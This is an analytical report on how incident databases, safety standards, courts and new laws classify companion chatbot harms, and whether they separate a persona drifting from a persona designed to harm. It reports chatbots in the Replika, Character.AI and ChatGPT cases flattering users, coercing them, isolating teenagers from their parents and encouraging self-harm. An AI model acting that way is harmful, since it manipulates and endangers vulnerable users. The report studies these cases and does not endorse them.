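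Assistants and companions are also becoming harder to tell apart. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users told OpenAI that the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend, much as Replika's users had two years earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. If a user picks the friendly ChatGPT and comes to depend on it, readers of an incident record will learn very little from the word "assistant" about whether its persona failed.

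## How do incident trackers record these cases now?

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's monitor has a field for whether a chatbot kept to its intended character. Both record something about cause, and the database also has a field for intent, so a reader might try to infer the answer from those.

### The fields in the AI Incident Database

Editors write a title and a description for each record, often add a timeline, and list the AI systems involved, who allegedly developed and deployed them, and whom they harmed. Software then adds labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published sources. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the labels.

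| Field | What it records | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and subdomain | The kind of risk | 7 domains, divided into 23 subdomains |
| Entity | The main cause of the risk | AI, human, other |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal" | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | When the risk occurs | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

Intent looks the most promising, but the definition does not specify whose goal it means. Suppose an author writes a coercive husband for adults who enjoy dark romance, and a child finds the character. The author intended the coercion but not the harm to the child, so the label "unintentional" would be accurate only for the harm.

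The Entity category has a similar weakness. Its definition gives "generating harmful content" as an example of a risk caused by AI, which fits nearly every harmful chatbot reply, whether or not the reply followed the character's definition. Timing helps even less, because 958 of the 988 incidents counted on the page (97%) are labeled "post-deployment". Harm that comes from a character's design still happens in the chat, after deployment.

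Two subdomains come fairly close to covering persona breakdown. One is for systems that fail to perform reliably, and the other is for systems that act against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. No subdomain specifically covers chatbots that harm people by behaving as their designers wanted.

The labels also depend on news coverage, because their definitions refer to how a risk "is presented". The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify the database's reports. It says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but warns that some labels are probably still wrong.

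### Eight records and their labels

The eight records compared here are from the AI Incident Database, and all have the timing label "post-deployment". Three concern Replika: its unwanted sexual messages (Incident 456), its sudden rejections (Incident 474) and Chail's plot against the Queen (Incident 569). Four concern Character.AI: the cases of Setzer (Incident 826), J.F. (Incident 863) and R. (Incident 1498), and characters posing as therapists (Incident 951). The last, Incident 1192 (2025), concerns Adam Raine and ChatGPT.

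| Record | Subdomain | Entity | Intent | Could a reader tell breakdown from design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456: Replika's sexual messages | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI | Unintentional | No. The label suggests an accident, but the record has no evidence of what the company wanted |
| 474: Replika's rejections | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Human | Intentional | Partly. The labels fit a deliberate change |
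| 569: Chail | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | AI | Unintentional | No. Nothing shows how the companion was meant to respond |
| 826: Setzer | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | AI | Unintentional | No. The record mentions a *Game of Thrones* character but not its definition |
| 863: J.F. | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI | Unintentional | No. The record names no character |
| 951: "Therapists" | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | AI | Unintentional | No. The allegations fit both |
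| 1192: Raine | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | AI | Unintentional | No. The record mentions both design choices and failed safeguards |
| 1498: R | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI | Unintentional | Partly, from two characters' names but not from the labels |

R's record would probably have the same labels if a gentle character had unexpectedly turned on her. The useful evidence is in the list of systems, where the editor named "Mafia Husband", "School Bully" and "Best Friend". The record also lists these chatbots, alongside the company, as alleged developers and deployers. Whoever wrote the characters belongs in that list instead of the chatbots, but is missing from it.

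Editors decide whether to name the characters, and the other three Character.AI records list only "Character.ai" as the system. The Chail record lists Chail as a deployer alongside Replika, perhaps because he shaped his companion by talking to it, but it does not specify which traits came from him.

The labels on the Replika rejections are the most informative of the eight. "Human" and "intentional" fit a company that deliberately removed a feature. But the definition of a human cause also includes improper use, and the subdomain is about users who rely on AI too much, so "human" might refer to the users. The description also mentions companions that lost memories. The company presumably didn't intend that, but the record has a single intent label that covers both the memory loss and the rejections.

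The records for Setzer and Raine have identical labels, although Setzer used a companion character and Raine used a general assistant. Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT worked as designed, while OpenAI has described safeguards that failed. The label "unintentional" doesn't settle that disagreement, because it may mean only that nobody wanted him to die.

The therapist record lists Setzer and J.F. as the people harmed, but each also has his own record, so adding up the records would count both teenagers twice. The categories are also inconsistent, with J.F.'s case classified as "toxic content" in one record and "overreliance" in the other. The editor acknowledges the overlap and notes that early reporting on Setzer focused on a *Game of Thrones* character rather than a therapist.

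The allegations in that record also fit both categories. Lawsuits claim that the therapist characters reinforced dangerous beliefs instead of challenging them. This suggests persona breakdown, because a therapist who never challenges a client is bad at the job. But in a New York Times report attached to the record, psychologists warn that such chatbots are "programmed to reinforce" a user's thinking, which suggests that the harm came from the design.

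The database gives the same labels to some of these eight cases even though their mechanisms appear to differ, and it labels two records of the same boy differently. The eight cases are well known and were not drawn at random, so they can't show how accurate the database's labels are in general.

### An older taxonomy of technical failures

The database also hosts a taxonomy that deals with causes more directly, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor proposed it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. It has labels for a system's goal, the methods used to build it, and the technical failure that led to harm.

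The worked example is a Facebook translation error. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. An annotator can easily tell from the news that the system's goal was translation. The annotator then uses earlier translation incidents and expert knowledge to infer how the system probably worked, and suggests a cause, such as too little training data.

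The annotator marks each label "known" if almost certain of it and "potential" if it is only probable. The annotator attaches the passages that support the label and can explain the reasoning. When Pittaras and McGregor had experts label about 12% of the database this way, roughly half of the labels were "potential". The MIT labels on the eight records have no such marker, so "unintentional" looks equally certain on all seven records with that label.

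None of the eight records has GMF labels. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists only 18 incidents in which the system's known goal was to be a chatbot. The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", in which a system performs poorly in situations unlike those it was trained on. This label could describe some persona breakdowns. Annotators can also add new labels, so they could add one for persona drift.

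A harmful persona that works as intended is much harder to classify with GMF, which covers only technical causes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who work on the database, reviewed its difficulties in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). They point out that the database also includes incidents where AI causes harm "without technical failings", and suggest that GMF need not apply to those. If "Mafia Husband" behaved as written, R's case is probably one of them.

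GMF annotators look to earlier incidents for likely causes, so a mistaken explanation of one companion case could influence the labels on the next.

### The OECD monitor's machine-written reasons

The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead to harm, directly or indirectly. "Malfunction" seems to cover persona breakdown, and a harmful design would presumably come under "development". But entries in the OECD's incident monitor don't have to specify which of the three applies. The monitor's software writes a short explanation of why each event counts as an incident, and the explanation only needs to establish that people used an AI system and came to harm. The monitor also carries a warning that its text should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

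OECD's *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* describes the advances as "a malfunction or misuse of its conversational capabilities", and its next sentence refers to "the use or malfunction of an AI system". Misuse usually means that somebody used a working product badly, not that the product failed. Neither word fits the possibility that the advances helped to sell subscriptions.

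OECD's entry *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* collects eight articles from September 2025, most of them about user-created characters that impersonated celebrities and had sexual or manipulative conversations with teenagers. The software wrote a separate explanation for each article. Four of the eight explanations mention malfunction, always together with use, misuse or poor safeguards.

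The phrase "malfunction or inadequate use safeguards" appears only in the explanation for a Futurism article, where it refers to the platforms' failure to prevent the conversations. The malfunction was therefore in the protection around the characters. The explanation at the top of the entry is identical to the one for a Breitbart article, which uses the phrase "malfunction or misuse". Someone who reads only the top of the entry could easily mistake one article's wording for a finding about the whole case.

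In the Setzer case, OECD's *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* attributes the harm to the chatbot's "use", and none of the explanations for its six articles mentions a malfunction. The main explanation first describes the use as having "directly led" to Setzer's death, then as having "indirectly caused" it. The software also classed two of the six articles as background information rather than incident reports. The labels "use" here and "malfunction" in the celebrity entry don't establish that Daenerys stayed in character and the celebrities didn't.

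Only one of the five entries compared here mentions design. The text of OECD's *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* (2023) links the harm to the system's "use and its interaction design", which fits a companion that rejects its partner because the company changed it. But the entry's labels, which cover matters such as industry, type of harm and the people affected, don't record that design was involved.

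The labels need checking too. OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", although nobody died. Its explanation is reasonably careful and describes Replika's responses as "indirectly" contributing to Chail's attempt.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to code how such harms arise. It covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection. The researchers left out the OECD's monitor because it gathers incidents automatically and defines them more broadly.

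Two of the researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they reached a decision. They could assign more than one failure mode to an incident, which is presumably why some group totals in the table are smaller than the sum of the counts within them.

| Group | Total | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
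| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), guardrail failure (13), commonsense failure (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), unclear capabilities or limits (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

Li and colleagues define the "design" group as failures that arise from a system's design and that safety features or a better implementation can't fix. Its three failure modes cover scraped or poor data and the cost of running models. None covers a harmful persona, although the definition could describe a character written to be abusive.

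The closest category to persona breakdown is "failure to comply with contextual norms", which covers systems that fail to meet users' expectations, for example by producing gibberish. Because the category depends on users' expectations and not the designer's intention, someone classifying incidents could reasonably have applied it to Lily Rose, the Replika companion who rebuffed her "husband" as the company wanted.

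Guardrail failure could apply to the case of R, who seems to have received no crisis message after describing a suicide attempt, but it would leave out the coercion that "Mafia Husband" was probably written to perform. The published definitions included no specific way to record harm a chatbot caused by staying in character, regardless of how the researchers coded individual companion cases.

Li and colleagues treat the links between failures and harms only as correlations, but when reports did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst case. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if that was the wrong decision. This may be a sensible way to rank risks, but applying it to intent would record a guess about the designer as a finding.

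### Newer labels

Besides its older labels, the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker now rates the severity of 13 kinds of harm, assigns a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and lets readers filter incidents by the AI system's purpose. That filter might help someone find companion chatbots, but it can't show whether they behaved as intended. The AI Incident Database's record of the Replika rejections refers to 24 subdomains, while the other seven records refer to 23, but it doesn't identify the extra one.

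Other taxonomies focus on harm. Li and colleagues used AIAAIC's harm taxonomy as a starting point for their own. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made another, which distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. The record of Replika's sexual messages has some of the Georgetown labels, including "yes" for a kind of intangible harm and "no" for whether the AI was part of a physical system, but none for why the messages were sexual.

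In the MIT repository's labels, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by humans. These increases are more likely due to scammers using deepfakes than to companies designing cruel companions. About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and the share involving fraud and manipulation has also risen.

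### Harm that builds up over months

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as a harmful or nearly harmful "event". AIAAIC's definition also requires the event to be "sudden". These definitions fit a car crash well but a teenager's gradual attachment to a chatbot over ten months poorly.

The records date these cases inconsistently. Setzer's and Raine's records give the day each died, which was about ten months after Setzer joined Character.AI and months after Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT. J.F.'s gives the date of his mother's lawsuit, and R's gives roughly when she started using the app. A chart of these incidents over time would therefore mix dates when harm began, dates when it ended, and the date of a later legal filing.

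Paeth and colleagues also note that a long incident may involve several versions of a system, each with its own failures. Raine talked to more than one version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT could have followed its design in one month and departed from it in another, but his record has only one set of labels. The editor's timeline covers his conversations, his suicide attempts and the lawsuit, but not updates to ChatGPT.

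Some harm never produces an event that a journalist would report. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a companion chatbot is easier company may not appear in any database. In 499 incidents, Li and colleagues coded over-reliance once, addiction once, and impersonation or identity theft 108 times. They warn that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in these collections, and they think addiction and isolation may mostly affect the people who use the chatbots.

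The coding method may have lowered those two counts further, because coders recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident. They could have recorded a death and left out the dependence that came before it, so the low counts aren't evidence that dependence is rare.

The AI Incident Database could capture some of the missing cases as "variants". A variant is an incident with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already on file. It doesn't need a news report, so users could in principle submit small harms that no newspaper would cover. But an editor can't decide whether two incidents share a cause without knowing how each came about. For example, two incidents in which a child was hurt are probably variants if "Mafia Husband" caused both, but may not be if different characters on Character.AI did.

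## How do safety engineering and law separate malfunction from harmful design?

Carmakers, medical-device regulators and courts dealt with products that hurt people while working as intended long before anyone recorded chatbot harm. Each has a way to distinguish this kind of harm from harm caused by a malfunction, but none of these methods can be applied to chatbots without changes.

### A car that brakes on a clear road

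Suppose a car on a motorway brakes hard even though the road ahead is clear. A short circuit or a software bug may have sent a false command to the brakes. Hazards from faults like these fall under ISO 26262, a series of international standards for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

But a car can be dangerous without having a fault. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a companion standard on the safety of intended functions, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes as it should for a vehicle.

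ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the car deviate from it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults and traces them to two kinds of insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a system that can't reliably tell signs from cars. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, so a car may follow too closely because nobody fully specified a safe distance.

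Matching persona breakdown with ISO 26262 and persona-design harm with ISO 21448 works for simple cases. If a company loaded the wrong system prompt by mistake and its counselling chatbot answered as a bully, that would be a fault. If "Mafia Husband" was coercive because its author wrote it that way, the character behaved as designed.

Most persona breakdowns don't fit this scheme, though. Qwen was running as trained when it promised a frightened user lifelong company, and another copy could have drifted in the same way. A car engineer would probably call this a performance insufficiency, because the model can't reliably hold its character through an emotional conversation. ISO also assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. Drift and a missing age check would therefore come under the same standard, drift as a limit on performance and the missing check as a gap in the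 specification.

Harmful characters are also an awkward fit because both car standards assume that the developer wants a safe journey, whereas some adults want a fictional husband who threatens them. The lack of an age check is an insufficiency of specification, but the character's coercion is part of what its author asked for. ISO defines unreasonable risk partly by "valid societal moral concepts", and people agree much less about violent fiction than about car crashes.

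The definition of intended behaviour is more useful. ISO bases it on what the developer considers normal and notes that drivers may expect something else. The man who had "married" Replika's Lily Rose also expected something different from what its developer considered normal. But the definition also allows for the known limits of the technology. If we applied that to chatbots, a company could announce that its models drift from their intended character and then count the drift as intended behaviour. Drift should still count as a breakdown, even when it is a known limit.

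### Misuse that a designer should expect

ISO 21448 also requires designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while the car is steering itself. In one of the standard's examples, a car has a camera to detect inattentive drivers. Harm occurs only if the car steers wrongly, the driver isn't paying attention, and the camera doesn't detect the inattention.

R's case has a similar structure. The characters were coercive, and nothing kept out a child below the minimum age. An engineer following the standard would examine the characters' conduct and the missing protection separately, and would not treat the child's age as an excuse, since children predictably lie about their age.

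This approach would also weaken OpenAI's defence in the Raine case that Adam misused ChatGPT. A teenager using a chatbot without a parent's consent is about as foreseeable as a driver getting sleepy. The standard does exclude people who use a system intending to cause harm, and a company might argue that this covers someone planning suicide. But car engineers were presumably thinking of people who would use a vehicle to hurt others, and a chatbot's guardrails are supposed to protect suicidal users.

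### Coding the problem before the cause

Medical device regulators often receive a report before anyone knows what went wrong, so the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has separate codes for the observed problem and for its cause. IMDRF's draft guide, *Considerations for the Selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (2024), explains how to use them. American reports also use IMDRF's seven groups of codes, as FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* shows.

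The "A" codes describe the problem somebody observed and, according to the guide, should be "factual and not speculative". The "D" codes give the root cause the manufacturer identified after investigating. Other groups cover the component involved, the type of investigation, its findings, the patient's symptoms and the effect on the patient's health. The table shows five of the guide's worked cases.

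| What happened | Observed problem | Cause after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A hip implant snapped when its owner fell during intensive sport | Break | Failure to follow instructions |
| The arm of a surgical lamp gave way | Break | End of life; component failure |
| A fine tube snapped during eye surgery | Break | Related to the procedure |
| A laboratory test missed an uncommon variant of a pathogen | False negative result | Device design |
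| A glucose monitor showed 9 when the true level was far higher | Low test results | Linked to the device, but not traceable further |

The three breaks look alike in the second column, but their causes have little in common. If the person filing the first report had to choose a cause, they would often be guessing, and later readers could mistake the guess for a finding.

A manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can file a complete report, because each group has a code for missing information. The code "Conclusion Not Yet Available" means that the investigation is unfinished, while "Cause Not Established" can mean that it ended without finding a cause. Reporters are expected to update their codes as they learn more. In one example, a patient falls from a faulty wheelchair and doctors suspect bleeding in the skull. The first report records the bleeding, and a follow-up replaces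 it with concussion.

In chatbot cases, the harmful conduct is often known before its cause. The user's email in the Kentucky complaint describes a chatbot that mocked someone and told them to kill themselves. A coder could record that conduct immediately and leave the cause open. If the character's definition later turned out to describe a bully, the coder could add the cause without changing the description of the conduct. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's single "unintentional" label requires a judgement about intent that early news reports usually can't support.

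However, the IMDRF guide's rule against recording a device's normal function as a problem would cause trouble for companion chatbots. Under this rule, a coder would not record an infusion pump's alarm as a problem if it sounded because the tank was empty. A coder who applied the rule strictly to companions might leave out the coercion in R's case because a "Mafia Husband" is normally coercive. For chatbots, coders should record the harmful conduct as the observed problem, whether or not it was normal for the character.

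The laboratory test shows that device regulators can record a design fault when nothing broke. The test worked as built, but its designers had not allowed for every variant of the pathogen. The guide also describes a defibrillator that worked as built and was not at fault. It gave no shock to a patient who then died, but the manufacturer found that it had correctly detected that a shock was not appropriate. The report therefore excludes a device problem and codes the death as unrelated to the device.

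A larger difference is that a device's manufacturer can usually examine it. The manufacturer never got back the glucose monitor in the table, so the investigation confirmed the fault without finding its cause. Chatbot trackers usually lack the evidence too, because the company has the logs, the system prompt and often the character's definition. Many chatbot records would therefore stay at "Cause Not Established", which is more accurate than a guess.

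### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American product law makes a distinction much like the one between persona breakdown and persona-design harm. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings.

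If one chair in a thousand leaves the factory with a badly glued leg, that chair has a manufacturing defect. If every chair in the range tips over because its legs are too close together, the range has a design defect, and the obvious alternative is a design with the legs farther apart.

The definition of a manufacturing defect almost fits persona breakdown. But lawyers usually find such a defect by comparing one product with others from the same line. Everyone using the same version of ChatGPT talks to the same model, so when it drifts in one conversation, there is no badly made copy to compare with a good one. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's Model Spec is the intended design and that the flattering version of GPT-4o departed from it, but it would probably be easier to argue that OpenAI designed a model too prone to flattery.

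In a lawsuit, "design defect" can cover both a character written to be cruel and a kind one that predictably turns cruel in long conversations, so the term doesn't imply that the designer wanted the harmful behaviour. If a tracker copied the term into its records, it would put the two mechanisms in one category.

### A reasonable alternative to "Mafia Husband"

Under the Restatement's test, somebody suing over "Mafia Husband" would have to show what the company should have done instead. Removing every villain would reduce the risk but would also take away fiction that adults enjoy, and the Restatement's commentary lists the range of consumer choice as a factor to weigh. A narrower alternative would keep the character for verified adults and interrupt the role-play with a message from the company if a user mentioned suicide. This would reduce the danger to a child with little effect on the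 story.

If a companion tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, a plausible alternative design is an ordinary farewell, like those in the wellness app Flourish. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the companion's behavior caused harm.

Some products are dangerous because the danger is part of their intended function. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of an exploding novelty cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. No safer version would provide the same prank, but according to the commentary, a court might still find the design defective because its value is so low compared with its danger. There is a strong case for treating an abusive sexual character offered to children the same way, but a much weaker one if only adults can access it.

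Not every state requires an alternative design. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt the requirement and kept a test based on what ordinary consumers expect. That test could work against someone suing over persona-design harm, because users would expect a character called "Mafia Husband" to be domineering. It fits a case like "Big sis Billie" better, since few people expect a big sister to flirt and give out a door code. Courts can apply the test without finding out what the designer intended, which makes it easier to use but less helpful for telling the two mechanisms apart.

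It is also unclear who counts as the designer. The Restatement's rules apply to businesses that sell or distribute products, so they probably don't cover a user who writes a character and shares it with strangers for free. The company that hosts the character is a more likely defendant, even when a user wrote the trait in dispute.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on a companion chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (case 6:24-cv-01903), the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued its *Order* (2025) in May in response to the defendants' request to dismiss the case, so the court took Garcia's allegations as true.

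Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product. The court noted that judges generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. In one earlier case, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive content. In another, someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed the company's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas it conveyed.

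Garcia's complaint objected to both the content of the conversations, which included sexual material and remarks about suicide, and the design of the app. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters with human mannerisms such as "Uhm". The court called these design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. It held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

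The ruling's distinction between app design and expression differs from the one between breakdown and persona-design harm. The missing age check and the mannerisms that many characters share fall on the app side. Daenerys's demand that Setzer ignore other women looks more like expression, whether somebody wrote it into her definition or the model invented it. The ruling therefore most clearly supports claims about missing guardrails. It is less clear how far it would support a claim that a character's personality was defective.

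The court also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that user-made characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data". If that were proved, the company would find it harder to blame a character's author, but it would not show who set a particular trait.

The court also let Garcia proceed against Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. She alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, but Google disputed that it had contributed any proprietary part. If courts accept this theory, a laboratory could share responsibility for a companion that another company builds on its model. The court dismissed only one type of claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress.

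### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Character.AI also argued that its characters' replies were speech, which users had a First Amendment right to receive. The court agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but asked why words produced by a language model are speech. Character.AI compared its characters with those in video games, which American courts protect as speech, but the court said the company had not explained how the two were similar.

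The court drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media, which distinguished between an algorithm that carries out a person's choice to exclude a message and an AI tool that decides for itself what counts as "hateful". The court thought Character.AI's output was more like that of the AI tool, and wrote that it was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". It limited this to "this stage" of the case, so it did not rule that chatbot replies can never be speech.

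Writing a cruel character is an expressive choice, but a model's unprompted cruelty may not reflect anyone's choice. If later courts follow Barrett's distinction, they might therefore give persona-design harm more constitutional protection than persona breakdown, even though the character's author wanted the cruelty. The *Garcia* order does not go that far.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the court's First Amendment analysis "cursory". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one might offer "false hope" to people bringing similar suits. The families settled in January 2026, and the dismissal that followed left both the product ruling and the speech ruling untested.

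### What the states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. The allegations concern a general assistant, but many could describe a companion. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* quotes the state's claim that ChatGPT's sycophancy is "designed to act like a friend" to teenagers.

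The *Complaint* from the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) also cites a memory feature, introduced in 2024, that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The state says that OpenAI turned the feature on by default, and alleges that it drew people into longer use by simulating a "personal" connection. A coder can check the default setting, but that setting does not by itself show that OpenAI wanted users to feel attached, since memory also saves users from having to explain their job again in every chat.

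In its complaint, Florida alleges that OpenAI deliberately gave ChatGPT its friendly manner and memory. It also alleges that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable" and gives users false information that OpenAI's advertisements don't warn them about, which resembles malfunction. Florida can argue that OpenAI misled the public without choosing between these accounts.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including strict liability for design defect and for failure to warn, but none for a manufacturing defect. This is consistent with the difficulty of finding one defective copy of a model that everyone shares, and it shows why the name of a legal claim is poor evidence of how the harm occurred.

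On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which led users to trust it (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states say that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and at times discouraged them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

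OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for different ages that many other AI products lack. If the states are right about agreeableness, some of the harm began with a trait OpenAI intended. But a company could want a warm assistant without wanting one that isolates teenagers, and OpenAI's specification has discouraged isolation since October 2025.

California followed with a lawsuit in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general accused the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public. These accusations concern OpenAI's conduct, so they don't by themselves show whether ChatGPT kept to its persona.

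Private plaintiffs have blamed design more directly. In an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a delusional disorder that put him in psychiatric facilities for a total of 63 days. His lawyers write that this was "not a glitch" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices. Because that wording is a legal argument that helps their client's case, a coder should look for supporting facts, such as an instruction, a default setting or an internal warning, before recording that the design was intended.

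### When is an assistant legally a companion?

New laws on AI companions often regulate the relationship between a chatbot and its user without requiring proof that anything malfunctioned. These laws define "companion" differently, so the same assistant could qualify in one place but not in another.

| Law | What matters most | Can a general assistant count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | What the chatbot is capable of | Probably |
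| New York's companion law | What the chatbot is designed to do | Arguably |
| China's rules, as drafted in December 2025 | Humanlike emotional interaction | Yes, if it interacts in this way |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | The harm that resulted | Yes, because there is no separate companion category |

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition because people also use it for other purposes.

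New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human or humanlike relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside New York's definition by citing its stated aim of being warm without seeking to form emotional bonds. Florida's allegations about memory and friendliness, if proved, would support the opposite view. In California, the parties could argue about what ChatGPT can do rather than what its designers intended. An assistant that can come to act as a companion might therefore be covered in California even if nobody designed it as one.

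Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. They also require companies to disclose, in certain circumstances, that the user is talking to a machine. California also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. None of these requirements regulates a character's personality.

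China's rules took effect in July 2026, when several companies closed their companion apps. China's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025, covering services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication while interacting with users emotionally. A general assistant could meet that description in a therapy-like conversation, whatever its maker called it. The draft also barred providers from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. That provision comes closer than either American law to targeting harm from persona design, but enforcing it would require evidence of the company's goals.

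The EU's AI Act does not specifically define companion chatbots. Its definition of a serious incident covers both incidents and malfunctions involving an AI system, provided they cause certain harms, even indirectly. These harms include death and serious damage to someone's health. Because the definition includes incidents as well as malfunctions, a death linked to a character that behaved as written could qualify without anyone first having to decide whether the chatbot had left its persona.

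The duty to report such incidents is narrower than the definition. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companion apps are not a high-risk category, though an app can be high-risk for another reason, such as recognising users' emotions. The maker of a leading general assistant may therefore have to report a death when a small company whose companion app is not high-risk would not.

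From July 2027, California's law will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. A rising count could mean that more users are in distress or that detection has improved. The reports don't have to explain how a chatbot was behaving before a referral, so they won't show whether it was in character.

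## Should trackers code the two apart?

No one seems to have published a proposal for recording whether a chatbot kept to its intended character. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Whose Risks Count?*. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and had AI models label each one. One label, with the options "within purpose", "misuse" and "unclear", compares the use that led to the harm with the purpose the provider presents. It covers how people used the system, not whether the system worked, so "within purpose" includes harm from a system's errors as well as harm from its design. Someone who confides in Qwen and someone who role-plays with "Mafia Husband" are both using the product as intended, so both cases would be labelled "within purpose".

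The arguments for and against separation therefore have to be reasoned from research on incident coding in general, and from the cases themselves.

### What is an incident record for?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They distinguish safety learning, which means using past incidents to prevent new ones, from accountability, which means making somebody answer for the harm. One system rarely serves both goals because they tend to require opposite designs. For example, people are less willing to volunteer a report if the regulator receiving it might fine them for its contents.

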